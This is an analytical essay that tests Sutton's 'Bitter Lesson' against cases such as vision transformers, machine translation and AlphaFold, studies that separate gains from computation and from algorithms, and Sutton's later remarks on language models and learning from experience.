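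These results strengthen Sutton's thesis but make his description of modern networks out of date. Convolution was a human idea about images that helped when data and computation were limited and mattered less once both had grown, as Sutton says built-in knowledge does. The vision transformer also follows his closing advice not to build in ideas about space or symmetry better than the networks he praised do. But convolution was useful for more than 30 years, and anyone with only a million images in 2020 had good reason to keep it. There is little sign that it held the field back, and it made the breakthrough of 2012 possible.

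The vision transformer still makes some assumptions about images. It cuts each image into square patches, which treats nearby pixels as belonging together, and it initially processes every patch in the same way. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* reports experiments that removed the assumption about nearby pixels entirely by treating each pixel as a separate unit. The results were better than those of comparable networks that kept the assumption. The obstacle is the amount of computation. With 196 patches, each layer compares about 38,000 pairs. With 50,176 separate pixels, it would compare 2.5 billion, more than 65,000 times as many, so patches are still useful for full-sized images.

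## Whether four cases can support a general lesson

Sutton moves from four histories to advice for the whole of AI. The argument has four steps:

1. Chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision all show general methods overtaking human knowledge.
2. These fields are representative of AI.
3. Computation caused the wins.
4. Researchers should therefore build in only search and learning.

The histories support the first step unevenly, since both Deep Blue and Harpy used a good deal of hand-written knowledge. The other three steps would need their own evidence even if every historical detail were right.

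### How Sutton chose the cases

Sutton introduces his examples as "some of the most prominent" cases of researchers learning the lesson late, so he picked them because of how they ended. This is a reasonable way to illustrate a lesson, but it can't show how often the lesson holds. Suppose programs in 20 fields relied on human knowledge in 1990. Sutton could have written the same essay whether general methods had since won in 18 of those fields or in eight.

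Nielsen points out that the essay ignores many other uses of computers. Nobody uses deep learning to build operating systems or pocket calculators. He writes that algorithms based on human understanding have brought far more progress in factoring large numbers than Moore's law has. A defender can answer that none of this is AI, but Nielsen thinks that answer risks defining AI as whatever people have failed to program by hand, which would make the lesson true by definition.

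The four fields also share features that favour learning. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* notes that they all have easily measured goals and plenty of data. A game has a winner, a transcript can be compared with the words spoken, and people can label photographs. Most organisations, by contrast, struggle to say what they want, let alone record everything that goes into producing it. In games, a program can also generate its own data with almost no effort, which is why Rogers thinks games are a poor guide to language.

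The same article offers Stockfish as a counterexample, because its network is hundreds of times smaller than the largest ones used by Leela. This example is less convincing, because Stockfish still depends on a great deal of computation. It runs its small network on hundreds of millions of positions a second, and the network was trained on scores that Leela produced.

The four fields are also not independent. Researchers at the University of Toronto helped bring deep networks into speech recognition and vision, and AlphaGo Zero used a residual network, an architecture developed for image recognition. The wins of the 2010s in speech recognition, vision and Go are therefore partly three instances of one discovery, that large neural networks work well on modern processors.

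### Machine translation

Machine translation fits the lesson well. From the 1950s, most translation programs used dictionaries and grammar rules that people had written. In the late 1980s, the IBM group that had developed statistical speech recognition applied the same formula to translating French into English:

best English sentence = the E with the largest value of P(F | E) × P(E)

Here F is the French sentence. The first factor measures how well the two sentences correspond, and the second measures how likely the English sentence is by itself. For example, the French word *avocat* can mean "lawyer" or "avocado". The first factor may be about the same for both translations, but "my lawyer called" is far more common in English than "my avocado called", so the second factor is higher for "lawyer". IBM's program learned the first factor from the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist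 in both languages.

Google Translate relied on rule-based software for most languages until 2007, when Google replaced it with a statistical system. That year, Google researchers reported that translations kept improving as they trained the language model on more text, up to about two trillion words. In 2016 Google began switching to a neural network, which reduced errors by about 60% in Google's own tests on several language pairs. Both changes reduced the system's reliance on hand-written knowledge and increased its use of computation and data.

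But machine translation adds less support than a separate case would, because one research group applied the same formula to both speech and translation. The translation programs also learned from sentences that people had already translated, so human examples replaced hand-written rules, as they had in speech recognition.

### Protein structure prediction

Protein structure prediction is a mixed case. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and a program has to predict the shape from the sequence. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did this so well at an international contest in 2020 that its median score was about 92 out of 100. Its designers had built in a lot of structural knowledge:

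- It treated the backbone of each amino acid as a rigid piece with a position and an orientation.
- One part of the network gave the same result however the whole protein was rotated.
- The network updated its information about pairs of amino acids in groups of three, because the distances between three points limit one another.
- It compared the sequence with those of related proteins, since amino acids that touch tend to change together during evolution.

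AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, removed the first two. It starts from randomly placed atoms and moves them step by step towards a plausible structure, and it learned about rotation from randomly rotated training examples. Removing them made it easier to handle DNA and drug molecules, which aren't made of amino acids, and DeepMind reported better accuracy on many kinds of combined structure. But AlphaFold 3 kept the groups of three and the related sequences. In one test, 4.4% of its predictions contained a mirror image of the correct arrangement in part of a molecule. It also tended to predict structure where a protein has none, so DeepMind trained it partly on predictions from a version of AlphaFold 2.

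The change from AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3 is in the direction Sutton would predict, but the breakthrough itself came from a system that combined learning with detailed knowledge of geometry and biology. Nielsen quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who credits rapid progress in protein folding and several other fields to this kind of combination. Rezende thinks the lesson applies more where knowledge is "weak or hard to express mathematically". This would also explain why computer vision researchers gave up hand-designed features for recognising objects but kept them for reconstructing scenes.

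### How much of the progress came from computation

Sutton calls Moore's law the "ultimate reason" for the pattern. TechTalks' *The real "Bitter Lesson" of artificial intelligence* objects that this is a category mistake, because progress in AI requires more than progress in computation. Several studies have tried to measure the two kinds of progress separately.

Thompson and colleagues collected records of performance and computing power in five fields, including chess and Go. They calculated how much of the variation in performance was associated with computing power.

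| Field | Observations | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather forecasts | 18–22 | error about a third of a degree Fahrenheit smaller | 73–94% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |
| Protein structure | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |

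As with the chess figure, the gains these percentages attribute to computing power can include some that came from better software. Suppose better software alone adds 50 Elo points a year to a program, while computers get 40% faster each year without affecting it. The program's strength would still rise exactly in step with computing power, so the same calculation would attribute 100% of the improvement to computing power. Thompson and colleagues answer that experiments within each field show that computing power improves results. For example, weather forecasters can run a calculation for twice as long to see what a computer twice as fast would achieve. Such experiments prove that computation helps, but they don't confirm the percentages. Thompson and colleagues also say that computing power's contribution implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed to use it.

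The individual results have further problems. For chess, the study measures computing power in positions per second, which would make AlphaZero appear to use far less than Deep Blue. In Go, programs typically fell about 400 Elo points above or below the trend, equivalent to a 40-fold difference in computing power. The protein result rests on five data points because hardly any of the roughly 200 papers the team reviewed reported how much computing power they used. Two of the five are the first two versions of AlphaFold, which differed in method as well as computing power.

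*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes another approach, which Katja Grace took in 2013. For chess and Go, Grace estimated how much each doubling of hardware speed improves performance and credited software with any improvement that Moore's law couldn't explain. Across several fields, the gains from algorithms were about 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware, which would make hardware responsible for half to two thirds of the total. This method can give software too much credit when a team buys a bigger machine, as IBM did for Deep Blue. Grace also warned that the estimates were optimistic, partly because fields that progress quickly attract attention, a selection problem that also affects Sutton's choice of cases.

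The cleanest comparisons run old software on new machines and new software on old ones, as the Stockfish experiments did. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) did this with programs that solve logic puzzles, using software and hardware about 20 years apart. The result was that better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware. In computer vision, Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to train a network to AlexNet's level fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. If the computation a dollar buys had doubled every two years, computation would have become only about 11 times cheaper in that time.

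### Why computation and methods are hard to separate

Newer studies concern language models, which have the best data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better methods had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started from that estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Computation grew about ten-million-fold over a similar period. Counted in powers of ten, computation would account for roughly 60% of the combined increase.

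When Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the new methods on small networks, however, the combined gain was less than tenfold. Most of the missing improvement seems to come from two changes that matter more as computation grows. One was the switch to the transformer from an older design, the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023 gives a gain of 352 times. The other change was a better rule for dividing computation between a larger network and more text. Together, the two changes made up 88% of the gains the team could account for, measured in powers of ten. But the team's networks had at most 29 million weights, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the extrapolation covers about five powers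 of ten.

If a new method helps more as computation grows, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between the method and the computation. Suppose an old method gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in computation and a new one gains 15. The old method with 100 units of computation scores 20, and the new one with a million units scores 90. If we add the computation first, it contributes 40 of the 70 extra points, or 57%. If we change the method first, computation contributes 60, or 86%.

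Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models on a test of knowledge and reasoning. They allowed for each model's release date and developer, so their study is more informative than a simple correlation. Training computation explained only 32% of the differences among all the models, but 80% to 90% of the performance of the best ones. GPT-4.5, the leading model of early 2025, used about 5,000 times as much computation as the leading model of 2023, while methods shared across the field became 7.5 times as efficient. The figures for closed models such as GPT-4.5 rely on outside computation estimates, although the main result held without those figures. The study left out reasoning models, which do much of their computation while answering.

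Data is a third factor. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using combinations of methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods 3.7 times. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had voted for, while the 2025 one was selected using a program trained to recognise useful text. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models. They also think newer methods mainly helped by making much larger amounts of computation usable, which is close to Sutton's view.

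Epoch AI found estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency ranging from 1.1 to 300 times, so the overall uncertainty is very large. Computation is clearly a major cause of progress, but these studies don't support treating it as the only one.

They also don't test Sutton's main contrast, between computation and human knowledge of a task, because they compare computation with better methods. The transformer, for example, is a better method, but it has no rules of grammar built in. If better methods account for a large share of progress, that is evidence against giving the credit to Moore's law, but not against the claim that general methods win.

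### When "ultimately" arrives

Sutton says that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective. In his strongest objection, Nielsen asks whether that means in 5 years, 20 or 100. A system that combines knowledge and computation could lead its field for decades without counting against Sutton's claim, because a defender could always say that the long run hasn't arrived.

Hand-written evaluation in chess lasted far longer than the essay's timescale allows. A defender could reasonably reply that Sutton predicts knowledge will help at first, so we should expect hybrids to succeed for a while, and that he is predicting the direction of change, not its timing. But the essay is more specific about timing than this defence suggests.

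We can test the thesis by measuring how quickly each approach improves with computation. Suppose a system with built-in knowledge starts 20 points ahead on some test and gains 5 points for every tenfold increase in computation, while a general method gains 10. The general method catches up after four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times the computation. If computation doubles every two years, this takes about 27 years. If computation grows fivefold each year, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates for the training of the largest models, this takes less than six years. But if both approaches gain 10 points per tenfold increase, the system with built-in knowledge keeps its lead no matter how much computation grows.

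Sutton's thesis would be wrong about a field if computation grew enormously, researchers worked seriously on both general methods and methods with built-in knowledge, and the methods with built-in knowledge stayed ahead. One such field would be an exception, but the general lesson would be false if this happened in most fields on a list drawn up in advance. The thesis passed this kind of test when vision transformers overtook convolutional networks as the amount of data grew. In 3D reconstruction from large collections of tourist photographs, methods with built-in knowledge have so far stayed ahead, although better networks may change that.

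### What Sutton has said since

Language models made the status of human examples much more important. In April 2025, Sutton and David Silver published the essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, the essay points out that current language models are built almost entirely on human data and calls for systems that learn by acting in the world.

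In a 2025 interview, Patel asked Sutton why a system couldn't start with human text and then learn from experience. Sutton agreed that this isn't a bad idea in principle but said that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad", because people get locked into the approach based on human knowledge.

AlphaGo is an obvious test of that claim. If human text counts as human knowledge, so do the human games from which AlphaGo and AlphaGo Master first learned. Starting from those games was not bad for either program, though AlphaGo Zero later played better without them. It also didn't commit DeepMind's researchers to using human games, since they dropped them within two years.

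Sutton told Patel that AlphaGo was "merely a scaling up" of the method behind TD-Gammon, along with a new kind of search, and did not mention the human games AlphaGo learned from. He also said that AlphaZero, unlike AlphaGo, used temporal-difference learning, as TD-Gammon had. But AlphaZero, like AlphaGo, learned its value estimates from the final result of each game.

By 2026 he was more cautious. He told Sequoia Capital that the move from AlphaGo to AlphaZero had made him feel vindicated but "could have gone either way", because prior knowledge can help. He called language models a positive example of the lesson because they made it possible to use enormous amounts of computation, and a negative one because the supply of human text eventually limits them. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he told an MIT audience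 "We just have to see" whether another approach will replace language models.

He also rejects synthetic data (program-generated training material) as a way around the shortage of human text. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data* gives one of the reasons, which is that somebody has to decide what to generate, and this brings human judgement back in. Rodney Brooks made a very similar objection to Sutton's essay in 2019, that human knowledge had moved to another part of the system.

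The number of cases that support the lesson depends on whether human examples count as part of scaling or as human knowledge. If they count as part of scaling, then AlphaGo, speech recognition, image recognition, machine translation and language models all support it. If they count as human knowledge, the clear successes are AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and programs like them, while in speech and image recognition one form of human knowledge replaced another. Sutton can't count human examples as scaling for the successes he cited in 2019 and as human knowledge for language models.

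### From the history to the advice

Even a perfect record in these four fields would not show that researchers should build in *only* search and learning. The winning programs all contained other human ideas, such as convolution or the rules of Go, and none of the histories includes a system built the way Sutton recommends. The best choice also depends on when someone needs a result, because a company that needs speech recognition next year gains nothing from a method that will take 20 years to win.

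The advice also assumes that computation will keep getting cheaper. In all five fields that Thompson and colleagues studied, steady improvement required exponentially more computing power. Without falling prices, each gain would cost many times as much as the one before, and built-in knowledge would stay useful for longer. Nielsen expects the lesson to apply less over time for this reason, though he guesses that computation might still become a million times cheaper over a few decades.

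Sutton's current project follows the essay's advice more closely than any of the winning systems in its historical examples did. At MIT he described an agent that would contain "nothing specific to the world" and learn everything from experience, with a core of perhaps five pages of code. He also said he could not yet show large-scale examples, mainly because neural networks still can't reliably keep learning without losing what they already know or their ability to learn more.
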